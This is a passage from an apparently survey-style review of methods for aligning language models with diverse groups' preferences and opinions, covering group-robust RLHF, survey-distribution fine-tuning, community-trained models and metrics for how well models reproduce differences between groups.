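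In theory, this makes the limit on the error in a group's reward shrink with the square root of the total number of ratings, instead of the number from that group. For a group that supplies 1 percent of the ratings, the limit would be about ten times lower. That is probably too optimistic, because a group's weights for the traits can be learned only from its own ratings.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on two more pairs of artificial groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. For school mathematics, the majority wanted brief, correct solutions, while the minority wanted correct solutions with detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score for the trained models' answers.

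| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not given | Not given | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

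SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for the smallest minorities in both tasks, though it remained well below max-min training that is given each group's true preferences. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15 percent. At that size, the minority may have supplied enough ratings to train its own reward model, and having to share traits with the majority may have become a disadvantage.

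The researchers built a shared preference into both tasks, which favors their method. A religious minority that disagrees with the majority about what makes an answer good would gain less from the majority's ratings. The table covers only the minority, so it doesn't show what the majority gave up. SharedRep-RLHF also still compares reward levels across groups. Its theory assumes that rewards stay within fixed bounds, which limits how far the levels can shift but does not give the groups a common zero point.

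*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict a group's preferences. During training, the network receives some of a group's survey answers and learns to predict the rest. After training on many groups, it can make predictions for a new group from a few of that group's answers, with no further training. Despite its similar name, the method does not try to protect the worst-served group, as group robust preference optimization does.

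This method's predictions were on average 7.1 percent better than the best alternative for 22 US demographic groups from OpinionQA, and 8.4 percent better for people in 14 countries. The alternatives included persona prompting and fine-tuning a separate model for each group. Each group gets its own predictions, so no group has to accept worse predictions to improve another's.

The network learns which opinions tend to go together in the groups it trains on. Zhao and colleagues tested it on groups defined by traits such as income, politics, race and sex, all of which are well represented in polls. The opinions of a small group that combines, say, strict religious views with left-wing economic ones could be harder to predict if no training group shared that combination. The network also only predicts survey answers. To change what a chatbot writes, a developer would have to use the network's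 scores to choose between the chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot further.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Max-min training focuses on the worst-off group, so a group that is only slightly better off gets no protection. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) instead offers a guarantee to every group that the developer names in advance. For a fixed set of answers to one prompt, some mix of those answers would give a group's members the highest average benefit if every member received the same mix. The group's distortion is the average benefit from that mix divided by the average benefit its members actually get. A distortion of 1.25 means that the best mix would have given them 25 percent more benefit.

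The groups can overlap. An older non-binary Mormon, for example, belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one answer. The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues learns a mix of answers for each named group and combines the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to. This avoids treating every combination of traits as its own group, which for ten traits would create up to 1,024 separate learning problems, most with very little data. The algorithm needs only one comparison from each person. Adding more groups only slightly raises the number of people required, but for the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 percent of users requires about ten times as many people in total as one that makes up 10 percent.

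With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

(b / 2) × (eᵇ + 1) / (eᵇ − 1),

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.53 when b is 5. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because a person who always picks the better answer, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how much the difference matters. No method can guarantee a lower limit for every possible population. But if nearly all of a group's members share a favorite answer that the KL limit allows the model to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

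Brodkey and colleagues deal with the missing zero by assuming that every person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that b is the same for everyone. Because they measure each group against its own best outcome, they don't have to decide which of two groups is worse off. They still have to add up benefits across people within a group, which preference data alone cannot justify.

Their main experiment simulated one comparison per person from real people's ratings of four coffees. Their method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote of the whole population. Distortion fell in every group tested, not just the worst-served one. A smaller study used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. Neither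 study trained a chatbot.

Every group can gain because the system gives different people different answers. In the two-group example, it could give the majority answer 1 and the minority answer 2 instead of a compromise. But it has to know which groups a user belongs to, and people with a stigmatized identity may have good reasons not to disclose it. It would also give answer 2 to everyone in the minority, although a tenth of the minority's choices favored answer 1. This would serve the group well on average but treat its members as more alike than they are.

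### Choosing whose feedback to collect

All these methods use ratings that developers already have. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues study whose ratings a developer with a limited budget should collect. They assume that a language model guesses most people's preferences from their profiles, and that the developer can replace some guesses with people's real answers. They prove that buying the answers that correct the most error overall can leave one group poorly represented, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum needs.

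The method gives each person a score that falls as the guesses about them get worse. It then repeatedly collects the answer with the highest estimated value, which depends on how much error the answer would remove, how badly the person is currently represented, and whether they belong to a group the developer wants to prioritize. In the setting that favors badly represented people, correcting the same amount of error is worth about four times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. Being in the priority group doubles the value.

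With this setting, collecting real answers for 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the accuracy gap between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on true preferences. The training experiments used synthetic personas, and the priority group was a random tenth of them, with no shared identity or outlook. Ding and colleagues also used OpinionQA answers from four US regions, but only to test which answers the method would select.

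A random group is an easier case than a real minority whose answers models get wrong in a consistent way. The method has to estimate the error in each guess before getting the person's real answer, so it compares the guesses with those of three larger models. Suppose all the models give a 95 percent chance that a disabled person would prefer a certain reply, but the person prefers the other one. The estimated error would be about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real error would be 0.90, so the method would be unlikely to ask that person. Setting aside part of the budget for randomly chosen questions would help developers find such errors.

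## Fine-tuning on survey answers and community writing

Preference training teaches a model about a group indirectly, through its members' choices between replies. Opinion polls record what the members think and how their opinions vary, and researchers can train a model on poll results to improve its subgroup fidelity.

### Training toward a distribution of answers

Suh and colleagues, who also ran the comparison of persona prompts described earlier, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. It contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 question-group pairs, each with the share of the group's members who chose each answer. They trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA does not use, with answers from 22 US groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. They tested the models on the other 133 questions, which come from the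 General Social Survey. A different institution runs that survey, so testing on it shows whether the training works beyond Pew's style of question.

In each training example, the prompt gives the group as the answer to an earlier survey question and then asks the poll question. Training moves the model's probabilities for the answer letters toward the group's real shares. Only a LoRA adapter changes. The training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is the sum over all the answers of

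p × ln(p / q),

where p is the share of the group that chose an answer and q is the probability the model gives it. The reverse divergence swaps p and q. Forward KL weights each answer by how many people chose it, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for one of those answers approaches zero. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. The table compares the two for a group whose shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

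| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every answer | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.97 for answer 1, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 1 for answer 1 | Infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that ignores half of the group, while reverse KL could penalize it only slightly, so forward KL suits groups whose members disagree. Suh and colleagues also tried minimizing the Wasserstein distance itself. The resulting distances were similar, and they chose KL because it also works for questions whose answers have no order.

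Llama-2-7B's average distance from the groups' answers on OpinionQA was 0.163 when it was trained only on each group's most common answer, the approach used for the earlier model CultureLLM. Training on the full distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.106.

### Results on new questions

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and tested them on questions not in the training data. The table gives the average normalized Wasserstein distance across the 22 groups.

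| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, prompt only | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, prompt only | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, where lower scores are better, prompting Llama-2-7B did hardly better than spreading answers evenly across the options, which scores 0.178. Resampling the human respondents gives a floor of 0.031. Fine-tuning closed 47 percent of the gap between the prompted model and that floor. The smallest model, once fine-tuned, also did much better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

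A model can improve on this measure just by becoming less certain. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a chatbot with one billion parameters on OpinionQA and cut its average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question, with no fine-tuning, cut the distance to 0.17, just over half of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on three surveys and found that training on about 3,000 individual answers was enough to bring the variety of a model's answers close to that of people's, although very small training sets made one model worse.

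Flattening alone is unlikely to explain SubPOP's gains, since completely flat answers score 0.178. But the models could have learned what Americans think in general without learning how groups differ. To test this, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the answers Llama-2-7B gave when the prompt named a different group. Among real people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. The prompted base model did not show this pattern, but the fine-tuned model did, even though its training data included only two of the six education levels.

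The result may not carry over to differences between countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which covers 12 countries in the World Values Survey, concludes that survey fine-tuning erases variation between cultures.

More data helps, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of SubPOP's training data produced 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to about 0.07. The existing questions came from 53 polls, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so collecting that much data from Pew alone would take more than 60 years.

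### Groups inside and outside the training data

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed between 38 and 54 percent of the gap on OpinionQA for each of the 22 groups. The gains were smallest for Muslims (38 percent) and Hindus (39 percent), who made up 0.7 and 0.9 percent of respondents in one of the Pew polls. On the General Social Survey, fine-tuning closed about half of the gap for both groups, so their gains were not consistently the smallest.

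These percentages depend on the correction for sampling noise, which is greatest in small groups. Suh and colleagues subtract the resampling floor from each group's score. If the squares of sampling noise and model error add up instead, as is usual for independent errors, the OpinionQA figures would imply that training cut the model's own error by about 49 percent for liberals but only 27 percent for Muslims. The true figures may lie between the two calculations, but the gains probably varied more between groups than the 38-to-54 percent range suggests.

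The researchers also tested 23 groups that were not in the training data, and fine-tuning closed 43 percent of the gap for them on average. Most of these groups are similar to ones in the training data, which included liberals, for example, but not people who call themselves very liberal. The gap closed least for Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and people whose race the poll recorded as "Other" (28 percent). After fine-tuning, the model's distance from Orthodox Christians was still 0.180, partly because so few of them took part in the polls. The tests did not include Mormons or widowed people, two of the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found hardest to match. The 43 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work for a group unlike any in the training data.

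### The Singapore study

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, after training models on subgroups of a single country. They used the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions and defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion or a pair of these traits. They fine-tuned seven open models on the most common answer to each question in 50 of the groups. The other 48, kept for testing, combined traits from the training groups in new pairs. For instance, the training groups included Malay people and people aged 55 to 64, but not Malay people aged 55 to 64 as a separate group.

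Fine-tuning raised average accuracy at picking a test group's most common answer from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4 percent without fine-tuning. The gains ranged from 2.9 points for Phi-4-mini to 36.4 for Sailor2-8B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages.

This is an easier test than SubPOP's because it tested new groups on questions already used in training. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning Singapore's usual answer to each question, without learning how to combine two traits.

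Before training, the models did best for Chinese, young, male and Christian personas. Training narrowed the relative gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-matched groups from 0.240 to 0.179, but widened the relative gap in error size from 0.280 to 0.336. After training, the best-matched group's average error was therefore 33.6 percent smaller than the worst-matched group's.

Error fell for every test group, and the absolute gap narrowed. The table gives Tan and colleagues' figures for each group, averaged over the seven models, with errors as a fraction of the answer scale.

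| Traits that define the test groups | Absolute gap before | Absolute gap after | Relative gap before | Relative gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and ethnicity | 0.081 | 0.070 | 26% | 33% |
| Ethnicity and religion | 0.043 | 0.034 | 15% | 19% |
| Age and religion | 0.107 | 0.078 | 34% | 37% |

The relative gap grew because errors fell faster overall than the gap between groups did. The model became less wrong about the worst-matched group, but someone who cares about how that group compares with others might not call this progress.

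Some badly matched groups gained less than others. Accuracy for Malay people aged 55 to 64 started near the bottom and rose from 39.7 to 55.2 percent, one of the smallest gains among the groups defined by age and ethnicity. Accuracy for Indian Hindus also started low but rose the most of any test group, from 44.3 to 66.9 percent.

### Why the two studies disagree

Suh and colleagues suggest that their gains were even across groups because each group had the same number of training examples. The Singapore study also used equal numbers, with 214 examples per group, so this can't be the whole explanation.

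The two studies' results look more alike than their conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the Singapore study, training removed 27 to 46 percent of each test group's error, a range only slightly wider than SubPOP's 38 to 54 percent. By the Singapore study's measure of relative spread, SubPOP's training widened the spread of Llama-2-7B's scores on OpinionQA from 0.29 to 0.43. Most of that widening comes from Hindus and Muslims, whose noisy poll results keep their distances high however good the model is. Without these two groups, the spread stays at about 0.26.

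The training targets may account for some of the remaining difference. SubPOP's models learned each group's full distribution of answers, while the Singapore models learned only the most common answer, which can depend on chance in a small sample. Suppose that 40 percent of a group favor one answer and 30 percent another. Among the 517 Chinese Buddhists in the Singapore survey, that 10-point lead would have a standard error of about 4 points. Among the 36 Indian Muslims, the standard error would be about 14 points, so the less popular answer could easily come out ahead.

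Tan and colleagues found no correlation between a group's size and how far its most common answer led the next, and they take this as evidence that small samples did not distort the results. But the same lead is less reliable in a smaller sample, so two groups can supply the same number of training examples even when one group's examples are much less accurate.

Tan and colleagues suspect that some groups are easier to learn because those groups' values already fit what the models learned in pretraining. That could also be true, but they did not test it.

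### When balance matters

When a developer divides a fixed number of training examples among groups, matching each group's share of the population is rarely best, even if the goal is only to minimize average error. *Representation Matters* (2021) assumes that each group's error falls as a power of its number of examples and that all groups are equally hard to learn. The best share for a group is then proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1), where p measures how quickly errors fall. If p is 1 and there are only two groups, one of which makes up 1 percent of the population, that group should supply about 9 percent of the examples. This is because the first examples from a small group reduce its error much more than a few extra examples reduce the majority's.

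Extra examples do not always help the group they come from, however. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on equal-sized training sets in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions and spotting toxic comments. For X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the model had trained on any. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 percent lower when the training set had none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

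A better predictor was how separately the model already represented the groups. The researchers took examples with the same correct label, such as X-rays that all showed fluid, and compared the model's activations for the two groups. When the activations overlapped almost completely, what the model learned from one group also worked for the other. They proved a version of this for models with a fixed internal representation. If the two groups' activations differ by at most ε in total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1), changing the mix of groups can change accuracy for either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In tests on two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or view raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference.

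These results probably don't transfer to opinions. Whether an X-ray shows fluid doesn't depend on the patient's age, but the right answer to a poll question depends on which group the model is supposed to represent. A model has to treat groups differently to match their answers, so examples from each group should matter more than they do for X-rays. Neither survey study reports training on an unbalanced set for comparison, so we don't know how much balance contributed to their results. Alloula and colleagues also warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not collecting data from marginalized groups.

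### Training on a community's own writing

Many communities have never been polled, but their members write a great deal online. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained models on such writing. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and found clusters of users who retweeted one another. They sorted these clusters into six communities, including keto dieters, people interested in weight-loss drugs, a community that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them.

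For each community, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets. Each tweet became the response to an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general examples so that the model could still follow other instructions. The fine-tuned models wrote tweets on 27 topics, and the researchers compared these with tweets from a model that had not been fine-tuned but had 250 of the community's posts in its prompt.

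An expert on eating disorders in social media judged the fine-tuned model's tweet to be the better match in 248 of 300 pairs. An automatic measure of the difference between generated and real tweets fell for five communities, for example from 1.19 to 0.50 for keto dieters. But it rose from 0.90 to 1.99 for the weight-loss drug community, so fine-tuning can make the match worse even with 10,000 examples.

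The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model of the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 on concern about weight and shape, compared with 13.3 for the model of the community that opposes them. The ranking is plausible, but the scores can't be checked against members' own answers because no members filled in the questionnaire. Chu and colleagues considered screening them directly impractical and potentially unethical. People may also answer a private questionnaire differently from how they tweet. The study gives good evidence that the models learned how most of these communities write, but much weaker evidence that they learned what the members believe.

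*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions, a format closer to a survey, to test models trained on Reddit communities. For diet forums, fine-tuning did significantly better than putting examples of the community's writing in the prompt. However, the paper calls its answer key "semi-ground truths", and this key also can't replace asking the members.

### Adding community models to a larger one

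Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release for their leading models. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves a large model unchanged and guides its responses with the output of several small models, each trained on one community's writing. By default there are six, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media.

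When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarize them all in one reply. It can choose the comment that best fits a group named in the prompt and base its answer on it. Or it can produce a distribution of answers from each comment, and the system averages these distributions, weighting each by its community's share of the population.

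On OpinionQA, the method raised ChatGPT's accuracy at picking a group's most common answer from 53.1 to 56.4 percent. Averaged across models, the gains were largest for groups defined by political party. On a set of international polls, the method improved the match to public opinion most for the United States and least for Nigeria, which is unsurprising because the community models were trained mainly on American text. With Llama 2 13B as the base model, the match to Nigerian opinion got worse.

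The system's main attraction is that developers can add a community without retraining anything else. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the system's distance from public opinion in Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent, and adding an Asian model reduced it by 5.2 percent for Japan and India. Results for other countries held steady. In principle, a community could also build and control its own model, and withdraw the model if it objected to how others used it. These experiments did not include community-level models, since each added model represented a whole continent.

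Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to check. The large model also has to summarize the comments faithfully, but on average its summaries reflected only about half of them.

The method did badly when Suh and colleagues tested it against full distributions of answers. It picked the most common answer more often than simple prompting did, but its average distance from those distributions on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than spreading probability evenly across the answers. The large model in their test was a version of GPT-3.5 trained to follow instructions. Such models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, so even good advice about a community does not help them much in reproducing the disagreement within it.

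### Who is missing from polls and online text

Fine-tuning on survey answers can only include groups that pollsters record and reach in sufficient numbers. SubPOP's gender categories are male and female, so training on it gives a model no direct information about non-binary people. Weighting the results doesn't help much for groups that pollsters rarely reach, because it can't add opinions that no one in the sample holds.

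Groups defined by a combination of traits have even fewer respondents. Tan and colleagues dropped every group with fewer than 30 people. Among Singapore respondents, this removed 10 Eurasians, 15 Indian Protestants and 8 Chinese Muslims. About 14 percent of respondents belonged to a combination of age and religion that was too small to use. The researchers did not try combinations of three traits.

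Online text can include some groups that polls miss, but it leaves out members who rarely post, and researchers usually don't know who the writers are. Chu and colleagues defined their communities by retweets, not by age, race or gender. They point out that doctors have long underdiagnosed eating disorders in Black and Hispanic teenagers, partly because of a stereotype that the typical patient is a white girl, and that their data may carry the same bias. They also kept only the tweets that were most predictable to another language model. This may have removed unusual writing, including the code words and deliberate misspellings that some of these communities use to avoid moderation.

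## Whether survey training reproduces group differences, and what else it changes

Most tests of survey training score each group separately. Because most groups' opinions are close to the population average, a model can do well on these tests by learning that average and still be wrong about how the groups differ.

### Scoring the differences between groups

To test for this, *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on accuracy, adaptability and structure. Accuracy is 1 minus the average normalized Wasserstein distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.

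Adaptability measures whether the model's answers vary between groups as much as people's do. The researchers calculate the distance between every pair of groups in the survey and take the median, then do the same for the model's answers. Dividing the model's median by the survey's gives a ratio, A. The adaptability score is A when A is below 1 and 1/A when it is above 1, so a model that halves the differences between groups and a model that doubles them both score 0.5.

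Structure measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in the survey's answers and the model's. It is the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances, with negative values counted as zero.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these components,

(accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3),

which is zero if any component is zero. With an ordinary average, high accuracy could make up for a complete failure on structure.

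Suppose 20 percent of group A, 50 percent of group B and 80 percent of group C answer yes to a question. With only two possible answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between the shares that answer yes. The table shows scores for four hypothetical models. If the groups are the same size, all four models reproduce the population average of 50 percent exactly.

| Model's yes-shares for A, B and C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
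|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The model that gives 0.5 to every group is wrong by 0.3 for A and C and right for B, so its average error is 0.2. It shows no variation between groups, and its overall score is zero. The model that swaps B and C also has an average error of 0.2. The distances between A and B, A and C, and B and C are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 in the survey, but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in this model. The median distance is 0.3 in both, so adaptability is perfect. But the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5, so structure is zero.

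The last row shows a weakness in the measure. A model that reverses A and C keeps every pairwise distance the same, so it gets a perfect structure score. It also scores higher overall than the model in the third row, which puts the groups in the right order but halves the differences. A low structure score is therefore good evidence that a model has misplaced the groups, but a high one doesn't prove that it has placed them correctly.

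### How well models place groups

Da Silva and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They divided respondents into as many as 687 small groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models answered as members of each group, responding to four questions about happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and whether most people can be trusted.

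The study covered six open models of about 2 to 31 billion parameters, each before and after two kinds of fine-tuning. It also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and, for comparison with earlier work, the older Mixtral-8x7B. For most models, it measured answers using both next-token probabilities and sampled responses. In total, there were 164 combinations of model version, question and measurement method.

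Median accuracy across these combinations was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06, and structure was the weakest component in 159 of the 164. A baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the same average answers matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 combinations. The baseline had the advantage of using the real survey average for each question, which the models had to estimate. Even so, the models' average error was more than twice the baseline's in 52 combinations.

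Making a model respond more strongly to demographics would not solve the problem. Before fine-tuning, the six open models and GPT-5.6 Terra understated group differences in 43 of 52 combinations and exaggerated them in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a rank correlation above 0.1 with the real pattern of differences.

Sampling noise accounts for some of these poor scores. The groups averaged about 39 respondents, so a yes-share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and many of the measured differences between groups are partly due to chance. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 1 on structure. Noise also makes the surveyed groups look further apart than they are, which would make an accurate model appear to understate the differences. Da Silva and colleagues do not report how well a second sample of people would score.

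Noise can't explain everything, though, because some models did much better on the same data. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which is possible only with a structure score of at least 0.38. An archived GPT-3 model scored zero on that question. Terra scored only 0.27 to 0.42 on the other three questions, which covered happiness, politics and trust.

### Training on a national answer

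This study followed the fine-tuning method of Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) in *CultureLLM*. They chose 50 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as migration, religion and security, and used GPT-4 to write paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, using each culture's average answer as the correct one. For Arabic culture, for example, they averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq. Fine-tuning one model cost about $6.

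The resulting models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on average, mostly on tasks such as recognizing offensive language. But these tasks don't test whether a model answers a survey as members of the culture would. The training data also contain no information about disagreement within a culture. They give one German answer to each question, so a model can't learn from them how retired Germans differ from German students.

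Da Silva and colleagues trained their six open models in this way on answers from Germany and, separately, from Mexico. None of the four test questions appeared in the training data. Six models, four questions and two ways of answering gave 48 comparisons for each country.

| | German training | Mexican training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in overall score, all groups | −0.024 | −0.014 |
| Comparisons that improved / worsened, all groups | 21 / 23 | 19 / 23 |
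| Mean change in overall score, groups in the target country | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Mean change in match to the target country's average | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Median adaptability in the target country | 0.75 to 0.50 | 0.62 to 0.42 |

Training on Mexican survey data moved the models toward the average Mexican answer but did not improve how they represented differences among Mexicans. Training on German survey data improved neither the models' match to the average German answer nor how they represented differences among Germans. The changes in the overall score are small, and one alternative way of calculating it made the mean change within Germany slightly positive. The results are therefore better evidence that this training fails to help than that it does harm.

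Adaptability fell more, and its fall is easier to explain, because the training rewards the model for giving one answer whoever is asking. In an extreme case, after German training, the smallest model's sampled answers about trust were identical for both groups in at least half of all pairs. Structure hardly changed in either country, but it was already too low to fall much.

The averages also hide large differences between models, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another. German training raised Gemma-4-31B's overall score on happiness among Germans by 0.37 but left its match to the German average almost unchanged. Qwen3-VL-2B lost about 0.11 on average under both kinds of training.

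*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the CultureLLM recipe in another way. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures and had every adapter judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. If training had taught an adapter something specific to its culture, it should have outscored the other adapters on that culture's texts. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score by the best score any adapter achieved, then averaged these ratios.

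For the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, this measure of distinctiveness was 0.76, so another culture's adapter often did considerably better than the culture's own. All ten adapters improved the model's judgments of Spanish texts, which suggests they had learned something general. Survey training also cut the share of invalid replies from 21.2 to 10.8 percent. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that this training mainly taught the models to follow instructions.

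They then added short scenarios from NormAd, a collection about acceptable behavior in different countries. Distinctiveness rose to 0.89 for Llama, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they also added Wikipedia articles, no model scored higher than with survey answers alone.

High values on this measure are hard to interpret. If all ten adapters behaved identically, each would tie for the best score on every culture, and distinctiveness would be a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.92 could therefore mean that its adapters specialized well or that they barely differed. Llama's 0.76 is more informative because it is possible only if adapters for other cultures often outscore the matching one.

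### Training on full distributions

If training on a single answer causes the loss of variation, training on the full distribution of answers should reduce that loss. Da Silva and colleagues tried two such methods on their smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B. One used 6,841 country-level answer distributions from 46 countries. The other used SubPOP's training data on US groups. The table shows medians across the four questions and two ways of answering.

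| Training | Match to the average of all groups | Variation relative to the survey (A) | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| German answers | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Mexican answers | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Distributions for whole countries | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| SubPOP, US groups | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Learning a full distribution is evidently not enough to preserve differences between groups, since training on SubPOP's data, which covers groups within a country, cut the model's variation by about half. Training on countries' distributions kept almost all of the variation and slightly improved its structure, even though that data had no information about groups within a country.

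The comparison gave the country distributions an advantage because their training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries in the test. SubPOP's training data had no questions on happiness or political ideology, and no data from outside the United States. SubPOP improved the overall score only on religious attendance, where its training data overlapped most with the test.

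The test was also much more demanding than the one SubPOP's developers used. The model had to answer for, say, a widowed Russian homemaker of a given age and education in 1995, rather than for a group defined by a single trait. Suh and colleagues' finding about levels of education in the United States can still be correct, but the new result shows that success there doesn't automatically extend to other countries and more detailed profiles. The result comes from one small model, so it can't establish which method is better in general.

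### Whether opinions go together

People's opinions on different questions are also related. If groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, a model could match both opinions separately and still fail to reproduce the connection. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters for the small model Phi-3. Each adapter was trained on a Reddit forum where members of one group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman.

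They compared ten of these adapters with persona prompting on Phi-3, using 193 World Values Survey questions and 500 sampled answers per question. The groups were men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

On individual questions, the adapters brought Phi-3's answers closer to people's for all ten groups, and by more than persona prompting did for eight of them. Phi-3's answers were already too uniform, and persona prompting made them more so. The adapters made the answers more varied, but often more varied than people's, which overstated disagreement within groups.

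To study the links between opinions, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to every question with ordered options. For each pair of questions, they then measured how closely the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups, which gave one set of correlations for people and one for each method. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 broad topics. The table shows how well each method's correlations agreed with the human ones, and the typical size of the error.

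| | Agreement, questions | Error, questions | Agreement, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

OpinionGPT and persona prompting both recovered little of the human pattern. OpinionGPT did better on individual questions, but it matched the links between questions less well and showed no agreement at the level of topics. Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that separate adapters may diverge in unrelated ways, whereas persona prompting draws every group's answers from the same model.

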